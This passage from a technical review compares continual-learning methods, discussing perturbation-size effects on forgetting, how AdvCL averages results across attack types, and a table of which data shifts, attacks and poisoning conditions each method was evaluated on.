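The effect of Intra-Smooth on clean forgetting also depends on the perturbation size, ε. Setting ε = 0.10 reduced forgetting to 2.70 points, but ε = 0.15 increased it to 6.04, and ε = 0.30 reduced it to 1.55. Liu and colleagues suggest that medium-sized perturbations give the model a less consistent signal, but each task had 200 test examples, so some of this pattern may be chance.

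Some of the five attacked conditions could arise naturally, such as typos, and others would only come from an attacker. Liu and colleagues average the results across all five, so a large gain on gradient attacks could hide little or no gain on typos. The gradient perturbations also don't correspond to real changes in text. When Liu and colleagues matched vectors altered by a one-step version of PGD to the nearest word or word part, they recovered the original every time.

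### Which shifts each method has faced

The table below also includes several methods from earlier sections, such as SACK (*Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning*) and Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification. AdvCL is the only method with results in all of the first three columns, and no method has results in all four. A dash means the experiments described here did not include that kind of shift.

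| Method | New tasks or drifting data | Corruption or similar disturbance | Attacks on test inputs | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | – | – | two or three attacks in sequence | – |
| Regularised continual robust training | – | – | four attacks in sequence | – |
| CLaaS | – | – | an adapting attacker | – |
| Robust training for AdvDA | monthly malware drift | – | white-box and black-box | – |
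| Robust features | new classes | – | – | – |
| AdvCL | new text tasks | noise, typos and synonyms, averaged with attacks | PGD and FGSM | – |
| SACK | new classes | contrast, frost and compression | – | – |
| Logit calibration and similar methods | new classes | – | PGD and AutoAttack | – |
| Task-to-task verification | – | – | – | rare, large shifts |
| Dark experience replay for safety | harmless fine-tuning | – | – | harmful examples in customer data |
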